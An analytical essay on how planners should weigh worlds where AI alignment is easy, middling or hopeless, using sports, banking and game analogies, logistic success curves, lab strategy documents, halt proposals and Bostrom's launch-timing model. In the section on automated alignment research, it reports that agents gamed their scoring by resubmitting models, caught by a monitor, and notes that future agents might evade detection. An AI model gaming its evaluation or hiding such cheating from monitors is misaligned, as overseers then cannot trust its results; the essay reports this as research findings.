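An ice hockey team that is behind near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) calculates when it should do so, using scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten-second interval. If the losing team pulls its goalkeeper, its chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%.

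A win is worth two points in the league table and a loss in regular time is worth none. Asness and Brown count a tie at the end of regular time as 1.5, because the team gets at least one point and might win a second in overtime. They work backwards from the final whistle, comparing the expected points from pulling the goalkeeper and from waiting at each interval. In the last interval, a team that is one goal down can expect 0.0065 × 1.5, or about 0.01 points, if it keeps its goalkeeper, and 0.0197 × 1.5, or about 0.03, if it pulls him. The opponent's greater chance of scoring doesn't enter the calculation, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

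Conceding another goal does matter earlier in the game. With half an hour left, a team that concedes a second goal could still have recovered from the first. A team that is one goal down should therefore pull its goalkeeper only in the last 6 minutes 10 seconds. A team that is two down should do so with 13 minutes left, and a team that is three down with 23 minutes 40 seconds left. The closer a team is to losing, the less another goal against reduces its chance of recovering. A losing position therefore justifies ignoring the bad outcomes only when those outcomes are also nearly equal.

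A team trying to maximise its goal difference should never pull the goalkeeper. Each minute without one lowers its goal difference by about 0.14 goals on average, because the opponent's chance of scoring rises by more than its own. The NHL does use goal difference as a final tiebreaker, which Asness and Brown leave out of their model. Giving it a small weight would not change the decision at the very end of a game, when keeping the goalkeeper would be better only if each goal were worth more than about 0.85 league points. As in bridge, a planner needs to know how much worse a big loss is than a small one.

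The exact times depend on the model. If the chance of scoring with the goalkeeper off were 25% lower than the data suggest (1.48% per interval instead of 1.97%), a team one goal down should wait until about four minutes remain. An earlier model by Zia Zaman recommended pulling the goalkeeper with 8:07 or 5:09 remaining, depending on which end the puck was at. A follow-up article, *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play*, describes the 2018 result as consistent with Zaman's model. But coaches usually waited until about one minute remained. That would be right only if the chance of scoring with the goalkeeper off were about 60% lower than the data suggest, which would make it barely higher than the chance with the goalkeeper on.

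One explanation Asness and Brown offer is that coaches care about their reputations. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses 0–5 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits and loses 1–2 can say it was a close game. Both losses count the same for the team, but the first is worse for the coach's reputation, so coaches have a personal reason to avoid a gamble that would benefit the team.

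### When other people bear the losses

A failing bank can have the opposite problem. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 but has assets worth only 90. If it closes now, the owners get nothing and the depositors are 10 short. The managers could instead make a risky investment that has a 20% chance of raising the assets to 120 and an 80% chance of reducing them to 60. The owners would get 20 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so it is worth 4 to them in expectation. The depositors' expected shortfall would grow from 10 to 0.8 × 40 = 32. The investment lowers the expected value of the assets by 18, but the owners still do better by making it because the law does not require them to pay the bank's remaining debts.

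Economists call this gambling for resurrection. When the government insures deposits, the insurer takes the loss instead of the depositors, who then have little reason to watch what the bank does with their money. The FDIC, which insures deposits at American banks, describes an expensive example in *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. At the end of 1982, 415 savings and loan associations, which were mainly mortgage lenders, were insolvent once intangible assets were excluded. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what their insurer had in reserve. Many officials expected lower interest rates to rescue them, so regulators let them stay open and grow. New laws also let them make riskier loans to property developers. The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, though fraud, weak supervision and a fall in property prices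 also contributed.

It is less clear that failing banks usually gamble. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) describes the belief that they do as common in banking research. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), by the same researchers, examined two periods that included financial crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that distressed banks reduced both their borrowing relative to their capital and the observable riskiness of their business. Regulation, managers' own incentives and the value of a licence to keep operating may each discourage gambling. If the licence might still be worth something, owners lose more from failure than the simple example assumes. The finding is an average, so it is compatible with a minority of banks gambling heavily and failing at great expense.

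A planner who says all the excluded worlds are equally bad should therefore specify for whom. An AI company that expects to go bankrupt unless a risky project succeeds may have nothing more to lose, while the public could still lose a great deal. If the aim is to do what is best for humanity, D_H should include the public's losses.

### Unknown outs

Magic players choose the cards in their own decks, so they can usually work out which ones would save them and how likely they are to draw them. Joe Collman, commenting on Ladish's post, considered this the main difference between the game and AI risk, where nobody knows all the outs. He warned people not to assume that something they think is an out really is one, or that the outs they know of are a large share of those that exist.

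If the second assumption is false, playing to a known out can reduce a player's chance of winning. Suppose a known out comes up 5% of the time, and playing to it raises the chance of winning in those games from 30% to 70%. This adds two percentage points to the player's chance of winning. But suppose outs the player hasn't thought of come up in another 10% of games. Ordinary careful play would win half of those games, while the moves that suit the known out would win only a fifth. This subtracts three points, for a net loss of one point. The player counts every position without the known out as lost, and so notices only the two-point gain.

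Another commenter said that one easily missed out is that the next few turns may be less devastating than the player fears. If so, almost any gamble on a particular card will do worse than ordinary good play. Pessimists about AI could be missing a similar out if they have overestimated how hard alignment is or how soon dangerous systems will arrive.

Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find. He said he knew of none and was working on things that an out might require. But he thought Collman's first warning mattered more than the second. If Yudkowsky is right, people currently have no outs, so the danger is that they will mistake a hopeless plan for one. He also worried that constant criticism would discourage people from looking for better plans. Collman replied that people don't have to explicitly assume that nobody else has found a better approach, or will find one. If they forget to ask,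 they will plan as if that were true.

Wizards of the Coast advises a losing player who cannot identify the outs to make the position as complicated as possible, even if that means taking some extra damage, in the hope that something unexpected will happen. That is sensible in a game where every defeat is equal. A commenter on Ladish's post took nearly the opposite approach to AI. To this commenter, the most promising plans seemed like tidying up a program without knowing where the bugs are, which can help with faults that nobody has found yet.

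## In which worlds does extra alignment work change the outcome most?

Extra work on alignment changes the outcome only if people would otherwise have fallen just short of a solution. If the problem is easy, they will probably succeed without the extra work, and if it is close to impossible, they will probably fail even with it. The work is most likely to matter in between. Pessimists can therefore have a good reason to concentrate on tractable worlds even if they think their actions could matter in the others too. But by the same reasoning, extra work matters much more in some tractable worlds than in others.

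### The logistic success curve

Suppose a planner groups worlds by how hard alignment is in them. Within one group, let s be the chance that people solve alignment in time, counting all the work they are already likely to do. The odds of success are s / (1 − s), so a chance of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a chance of 0.95 gives odds of 19. The log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Solving for s gives

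s = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance of success, s, follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against its log-odds. The curve is steepest where s is 0.5 and almost flat where s is near 0 or 1. Its slope is s(1 − s), so work that adds a small fixed amount to the log-odds raises the chance of success by about that amount multiplied by s(1 − s). Work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points when s is 0.5, about 0.5 points when s is 0.95, and only 0.2 points when s is 0.02.

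Larger contributions follow the same pattern. The next table shows what happens when a project doubles the odds.

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Nobody has measured whether alignment work adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success, but there is a simple reason to expect the probability of success to follow some kind of S-curve as work increases. Suppose success requires a certain amount of progress, and nobody knows exactly how much. One more unit of progress changes the outcome only if people would fall short without it and meet the requirement with it. Someone who puts the chance of success at 2% or 95% thinks people will probably fall far short of the requirement or far exceed it, so one more unit is unlikely to change the outcome.

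### An example with three worlds

Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.3 in an easy world, 0.3 in a middling one and 0.4 in a nearly hopeless one. The chances of success in these worlds are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.02, respectively.

| World | Credence | s | s(1 − s) | Credence × s(1 − s) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0143 | 15% |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0750 | 77% |
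| Nearly hopeless | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.0078 | 8% |

The middling world has 30% of the credence but accounts for about 77% of the gain from a little extra work. The nearly hopeless world is the most likely of the three but accounts for the least gain, and a planner who leaves it out still counts 92% of the total. In a strictly hard world, s is 0 and alignment research gains nothing.

This supports planning on tractable worlds, but not on the easy world, where current methods nearly suffice. The easy world contributes less than a fifth as much to the expected benefit of extra work as the middling one.

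The shares assume that a project adds the same amount to the log-odds in every world, but real projects vary. Based on the table, a project that helps only in the nearly hopeless world would have to add about 9.6 times as much to the log-odds there to match a project that helps only in the middling world. A project that helps only in the easy world would have to add about 5.3 times as much. An idea for very difficult alignment problems can therefore be worth pursuing even though those worlds look bleak, but it has to be much better than an idea for the middling world.

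Two other S-shaped curves give similar results. If the uncertainty about the required progress follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the middling world supplies about 70% of the gain. If success instead needs only one good idea, and researchers make the same number of independent attempts in every world, the curve is steepest at about a 63% chance of success rather than 50%, and the middling world supplies 66% of the gain. The exact share depends on the model, but the middling world supplies most of the gain in all three.

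A planner can't do this calculation from the overall chance of success alone. In the example, that chance is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 44%. The slope of the curve at 44% is 0.247, about two and a half times the true average slope of 0.097. The overall chance would also be 44% if alignment were certain to succeed in 44% of worlds and certain to fail in the rest, but extra work would then gain nothing. Two people with the same estimate of the risk from AI can therefore disagree about whether more research is worthwhile.

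### Counting log-odds instead of probability

Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles humanity's odds earns one point (one bit) wherever on the curve humanity stands. He offered this measure partly as a way to stay motivated, because near the bottom of the curve even doubling the odds changes the probability too little to notice. A reader of his post pointed out that the measure changes which worlds deserve attention. Expected value favours actions that pay off if the pessimist is wrong and humanity is near the middle of the curve, whereas log-odds give the same contribution equal value everywhere. In the three-world example, each world's share of the gain would then equal its credence, so the nearly hopeless world would supply 40% of the gain instead of 8%.

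Taken literally, log-odds are a poor goal. Another reader compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss that leads to a chance of either 0.1% or 1%. The coin toss gives a better chance of survival, 0.55% on average. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5% and make extinction slightly more likely. The same person might refuse to find out how hard alignment is, because learning the answer spreads the estimates out and lowers the average log-odds.

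The defence in that discussion was that log-odds should guide short-term choices, while the long-term aim is still plain probability. Suppose humanity's chance starts at 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds almost 17, bringing the chance to about 51%. Someone who judged each project by its immediate gain in probability would never start, even though the first project is as important as the tenth, because leaving out any one of the ten would lower the final chance to about 34%.

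One reader replied that people who really expect nine more doublings should already think their chances are good. That is why s is defined here to include the work people are likely to do anyway. Before the first project, a planner who is confident that the other nine will follow should use an s of 34%, and the gain from adding the tenth is 17 points, whichever project it is. A planner who expects no more help should use 0.1%. Counting log-odds and counting probability lead to the same choice of projects here as long as the planner has forecast other people's work correctly. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50% and later eased off, partly because effort matters more where the curve is steep.

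### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts scenarios for how hard alignment could be into three groups. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely enough. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, which correspond to hard worlds, safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

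The company described a "portfolio approach" that did not assume any one of these scenarios. It was built on two kinds of work, which serve different purposes in each scenario.

| Scenario | Better techniques for making AI safe | Better ways to tell how safe an AI is |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Help developers train beneficial systems | Show that the systems are safe |
| Intermediate | May be what prevents a catastrophe | Are essential for keeping the risk low |
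| Pessimistic | Fail, which is a sign that safety is unsolvable | Make it possible to convince other people of this |

Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in intermediate scenarios and little direct effect on the risk in pessimistic ones, as the logistic curve would suggest. But the research has another use in pessimistic scenarios, shown in the second column, because evidence that nobody can make a system safe could persuade institutions to prevent its development. In the easier intermediate scenarios, Anthropic expected to make progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI, which trains a model using written principles. In the harder ones, its best hope was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model.

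The document also warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. Signs of trouble might be sudden and hard to spot, so it recommends always assuming that "we still may be in such a scenario" until there is enough evidence to the contrary. This is weaker than assuming that alignment is impossible, which would mean not building advanced AI at all. It keeps worlds where alignment is hard in the calculation, which is close to the opposite of acting as if alignment is tractable.

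Anthropic nevertheless decided to build frontier models because some safety problems may appear only in large systems, and some safety methods work only on them. It acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. That harm is greatest in the pessimistic scenarios, so the portfolio is balanced only if the company would warn others when the evidence pointed to such a scenario.

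### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic's staff have become more hopeful about current models but have not ruled out the pessimistic scenarios. In November 2025 Hubinger wrote, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that his view was still close to the one labelled "Anthropic" on Olah's graph of difficulty. He also reviewed three possible sources of misalignment that he had listed about two years earlier. The first was that a model might become misaligned merely from learning to predict text, and he cut his estimate of a catastrophic problem there from 5–10% to 1–5%. The second, to which he had given 10–15%, was that further training might bring out a harmful character the model had picked up from its data. Researchers have seen this happen, but only in forms that were easy to detect. The third, to which he had given 20–25%, was training on long real-world tasks, such as running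 a business, that reward a system for gaining resources and influence. He thought developers had hardly begun that kind of training, so their success so far was weak evidence about the source that worried him most.

Leike was more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*, partly because he thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argues that if humans could eventually solve the problem, such a model could too. If he is right, much more work is feasible than human researchers could do alone, and some worlds that look hard are tractable. Hubinger supports the same plan but doubts that it will be enough, because people would have to align the automated researcher first, and in a race it might not have enough time left to finish.

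In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the view that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" but says people must face the risks without illusions. The belief could fulfil itself by changing s, which depends on how much work people do. If researchers all assume that their chance is 2% and stop working, they may turn a middling world into a hopeless one. Transformer reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

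The company's later statements also limit what its evidence covers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it in April, the company clarified that some passages were about failures similar to those it had found in that model, not about all future alignment risks. In September, Hubinger said that Anthropic had no solution yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one (凤凰网, *AI十年内会杀死全人类？*, 2026). That month, Amodei proposed that AI labs slow down their most advanced research (Olson, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, 2026). His proposal is at least a step towards halting progress while safety research catches up, which the 2023 document suggested for worlds near the pessimistic end.

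An outside critic, CA23 (2026), considers Anthropic's conduct more of a gamble. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* describes the strategy as racing to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 concedes that this might be the best strategy if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but expects the lead to be less than a month. A month of research, even with AI doing much of it, would be enough only in worlds where the remaining problem is fairly small.

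### How much does recent evidence show?

The best recent evidence that alignment is tractable comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the performance gap between their starting point and a model trained on correct answers.

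Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried something closer to ordinary safety training. They chose ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models. Each attempt could use one processor for about half an hour. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

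The best methods improved the scores for all ten failures, and they worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and whose ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

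In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training. This is encouraging for Leike's plan, in which each generation of models helps to align a slightly more capable one.

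All of this work depended on having a score to improve. The study did not test research whose quality is hard to judge, or failures too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test for them. It also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, the stage that worries Hubinger. Some failures may appear only when a model works independently for days, and each experiment on them would take far longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment could improve more slowly than capability. Their monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but a future agent might try harder to avoid being caught.

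Leike reports a similar boundary. His team spent much of 2025 working on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success, and made little progress. He thinks researchers can get around this by making more parts of alignment measurable. A commenter on his essay doubted this would work, arguing that every stage of research requires judgement calls and that closely related models may all make the same mistakes.

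The evidence should raise a planner's estimate of s wherever the important failures are visible and measurable. But Hubinger thinks a world with only those failures would be at the steam-engine end of the scale, where he already expected success. The evidence is less informative about the middling world, and it helps distinguish between worlds only to the extent that the results were more likely in some than in others. Suppose good results on measurable failures had a 90% chance in the easy and middling worlds of the earlier example and a 60% chance in the nearly hopeless one. The credence in the nearly hopeless world should then fall from 0.4 to about 0.31, and the other two should rise to about 0.35 each.

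With those credences, the average slope rises from 0.097 to 0.109, so the good news makes extra alignment work about 12% more valuable. The slope rises because credence moves from a world where work can do little to one where it can do a lot. News good enough to change the credences to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would lower the average slope to 0.085, because most of the credence would then be in the easy world.

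### Working for the last one per cent

People who expect alignment to go well also face the same argument. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. People kept asking whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working on it for the remaining 1%. According to the essay, 1% of something huge is still huge, but such a person's top priority has arguably become 100 times less important.

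Whether 100 is the right factor depends on what the 1% means. Suppose the researcher is 99% sure that alignment will succeed with or without extra work, and gives the other 1% to a world where s is 0.5. Extra work is then worth 0.01 × 0.25, which is 100 times less than if he were certain of the second world. If he instead thinks there is only one kind of world, with s at 0.99, the slope is 0.0099, and extra work is about 25 times less valuable than at s = 0.5.

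In the first case, the people urging him on want him to plan only for the 1% of worlds where alignment research matters. This leaves out the good worlds, which matter when he is deciding whether to work on something else. A loss of only about 1.01 in the other 99% of worlds cancels a gain of 100 in the 1%, so he should take another job if it would do more good than that in the 99%.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso acted on this reasoning in December 2025, when he left his AI safety job because, Transformer reports, he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models mostly do what their developers intend, and that more training has made them better at it. He cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave reduced a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. He suggests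 turning to problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, such as animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds and the danger that one person takes permanent control of the world.

But he has also said that the field would be in terrible shape if all its researchers quit, and that Anthropic's researchers should carry on. Because his confidence that s is high depends on their work, it is a reason for one more person to do something else, but not for everyone to stop. The essay about the 1% also recommends spreading bets across worlds, and its author does not think anyone should be 99% sure, all things considered. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in an easy world, as in the three-world example, has much less reason to leave than someone with a credence of 0.99.

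### Other kinds of work have other curves

The three-world example covers only the chance that technical alignment work succeeds. A good future may also need other things, and work on those can matter most in different worlds. Suppose the outcome is good only if people solve alignment and also avoid a war or a seizure of power using AI, and suppose the chance of avoiding those is 0.5 in every world. Preventing them helps in this example only if alignment succeeds, so the gain from a little work on prevention is proportional to s × 0.5 × 0.5. With the same credences as before, the easy world accounts for about 64% of the gain, the middling world 34% and the nearly hopeless one 2%.

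Adrià Garriga-Alonso says in his profile for MATS, a research training programme, that alignment is solved for current kinds of models and that human conflict is now the main threat. He is interested in technology that helps rivals cooperate, such as ways to verify what a data centre is being used for. Someone who shares his view of alignment should choose between such projects by looking mainly at worlds where alignment is easy, even though alignment researchers should look mainly at worlds where it is moderately hard.

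Work can also matter most near the bottom of the alignment curve. Halting the development of very capable AI would prevent little harm if people were going to align it anyway, but it could prevent a great deal where s is 0.02.

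## What can still be gained if alignment cannot be solved in time?

The premise that hard worlds are lost whatever anyone does could be wrong in two ways. People might never build AI that nobody can make safe. Or they might delay building it by ten years, which would give most people alive today ten more years of life.

### Why MIRI moved from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked mainly on the first of these possibilities since 2023. It had studied alignment for about twenty years, and its leaders later judged that a new research push it began in 2017 had largely failed. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent extinction. Politicians and the public, however, were more willing to listen than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide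 moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and a US Senate forum opened with a question about each guest's probability of doom.

MIRI therefore put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main aim is an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. If governments will not agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. It described such efforts as "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to, so it is pursuing what it sees as the best remaining chance if alignment is too hard to solve in time.

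Some readers disagreed with the change. One thought that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, which is weak evidence that it is hopeless. A reader who defended MIRI said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected a technical solution in time. As in the funder's case, the choice depends on how likely one thinks it is that alignment is hard.

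### What a halt would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out the agreement that MIRI's governance team would like governments to sign. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10^22. Many recent models were trained with more operations than the upper limit allows. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that AI needs, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

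The agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, and a limit on computation alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their plan would give up useful technology and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the race to superintelligence is worse on both safety and concentration of power.

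If the United States halted alone, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a deal between the two countries without global enforcement to hold for perhaps a couple of years. They want the halt to continue until, for example, alignment researchers have a record of solving such problems over many years. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

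A long halt to AI development could help in two kinds of world where alignment is hard. In the first, people could solve alignment but would otherwise run out of time, so the halt lets them finish. Some of MIRI's leaders hope that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their smarter successors. In the second, no amount of work would be enough, and the halt prevents catastrophe only while it lasts.

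### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026, AI Futures Project published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree on a slowdown that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They can check on each other because almost all AI chips sit in large data centres that are hard to hide.

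Under this plan, which the project calls Plan A, companies keep training more capable systems until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could finish in a few years. If they could not, the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely.

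Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, is less sure that a pause could last. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years and the New START treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to build something decisive with them. Training also takes less computing power every year, until a few scattered computers are enough to produce a dangerous system. Alexander concludes that the plan has to achieve its aims within a decade or two.

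The two proposals differ on how to use that time. Plan A would use AI systems as researchers because the deal may not last, while Scher and colleagues would stop before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research. They doubt that people could trust or control such a system. If today's methods already fail on systems as capable as human experts, Plan A could cause the catastrophe it is meant to delay.

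### What follows if a halt is unlikely?

The usual reply is that governments will not agree to any of this, and the proposals' supporters mostly accept that. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not yet exist. Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance, and he puts the risk of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the individual authors give slightly lower odds of 3–15%, and that they see a roughly 48% chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen.

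Friedman's objection is a good reason to doubt that a halt will happen, but it does not show that hard worlds are lost whatever anyone does, because an unlikely halt is still possible. The payoff difference in those worlds is the amount by which a plan raises the chance of a successful halt, multiplied by the value of that halt. This difference is 0 only if the plan cannot change that chance or if the halt is worth nothing.

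Suppose a campaign would raise the chance of a successful halt in hard worlds from 5% to 7%, and the funder values a halt at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100. The campaign then does 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 better than research in those worlds. If the funder's credence in tractable worlds is 0.3 and research leads by 10 there, the break-even loss is 4.3, so research is the better choice. But a single funder's research is unlikely to lead by 10. If it leads by 1, the break-even loss is 0.43 and the campaign is the better choice.

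People who work on alignment despite a small chance of success can't dismiss a halt merely because its chance is small. In the earlier example, the easy, middling and nearly hopeless worlds had credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and alignment work had a 95%, 50% and 2% chance of succeeding in them. Suppose a halt has a 10% chance in each world and would be as good as a solution. Each then matters only if the other fails. The table uses the logistic curve to compare the gain in each world, weighted by credence, from work that adds the same small amount to the log-odds of a solution or of a halt.

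| World | Gain from alignment work | Gain from work on a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0128 | 0.0014 |
| Middling | 0.0675 | 0.0135 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.0071 | 0.0353 |
| Total | 0.0874 | 0.0501 |

Work on a halt is worth 57% as much as alignment work overall, but five times as much in the nearly hopeless world. A planner who leaves that world out still counts 92% of the gain from alignment work but only 30% of the gain from work on a halt. If the chance of a halt is 5%, work on a halt is worth 29% as much as alignment work, and if the chance is 20%, it is worth 15% more. If half of all halts collapsed before they achieved anything, the figures in the last column would be roughly half as large.

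Nobody knows whether a year of lobbying raises the log-odds of a treaty as much as a year of research raises the log-odds of solving alignment.

### Bostrom's case against a long wait

The table leaves out the people who would die during a successful halt and whom a safe superintelligence might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tries to weigh those deaths against the risk of building superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

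His simplest model considers only the life expectancy of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy compared with never launching when

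(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% cutoff depends on how much life superintelligence would add. If it would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the cutoff is 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom considers a 3% annual discount rate, at which the prospect of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and the prospect of 40 years is worth about 18. With no other change, the cutoff falls to 44%. But he also expects life to be much better after a successful launch, and if each year is worth twice as much, the cutoff at the same discount rate rises to 72%.

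### What one year of delay is worth

Most real decisions are about how long to delay a launch, not whether to launch now or never. Suppose people can delay the launch by one year but learn nothing from the wait. If the launch would have killed everyone, each person gains about one year of life. This value of time before a catastrophe totals about eight billion years of life across the world's population.

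If the launch would have been safe, each person still lives through the year of waiting, but one in 40 dies during it and misses out on 1,400 years. That costs an average of

1/40 × 1,400 = 35 years.

Subtracting the year they live through leaves a net loss of 34. Delay therefore has the higher expected value only if the launch is more than 34 times as likely to be fatal as safe, which means the chance that it is fatal must be above 34/35. This is the same 97% as before, because people in the model face the same trade-off every year.

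In the terms used earlier, launching now gains 34 in the worlds where it is safe and loses 1 in the worlds where it is fatal. Someone who ignores the fatal worlds will launch, and on these assumptions that is right unless their credence in those worlds is above 97%. Bostrom's numbers therefore support the policy of assuming tractability more than the bare fact that time has value would suggest. The premise that nothing can be gained in hard worlds is false, but here the gain is too small to matter to most planners.

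### When waiting makes AI safer

A delay also gives researchers time to reduce the risk. Bostrom supposes that the risk at launch starts at some level and falls by a fixed percentage each year. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a safe launch (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

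If it starts below that level, they should launch at once. The formula gives these waiting times, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
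| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and further waiting adds little safety. If it is very slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. The longest waits are favoured when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

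In Bostrom's model, never launching is also the best choice if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it, because people then do better to keep the 40 years they have. With no safety progress, this happens when the risk is above 97%. A planner who knew for certain that they were in a hard world would be in this position. A permanent halt would give each person 40 years, while a launch would give them nothing. Hard worlds therefore have a clearly best action, even under assumptions that mostly favour speed.

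But nobody knows which kind of world this is. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.7 to worlds where a launch is always fatal and 0.3 to worlds where it is safe. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 0.3 × 1,400 = 420 years. Waiting a year and then launching regardless gives about 411. But if a year of testing would reveal for certain which world they are in, people could launch only if it were safe, and their life expectancy would be about 438 years.

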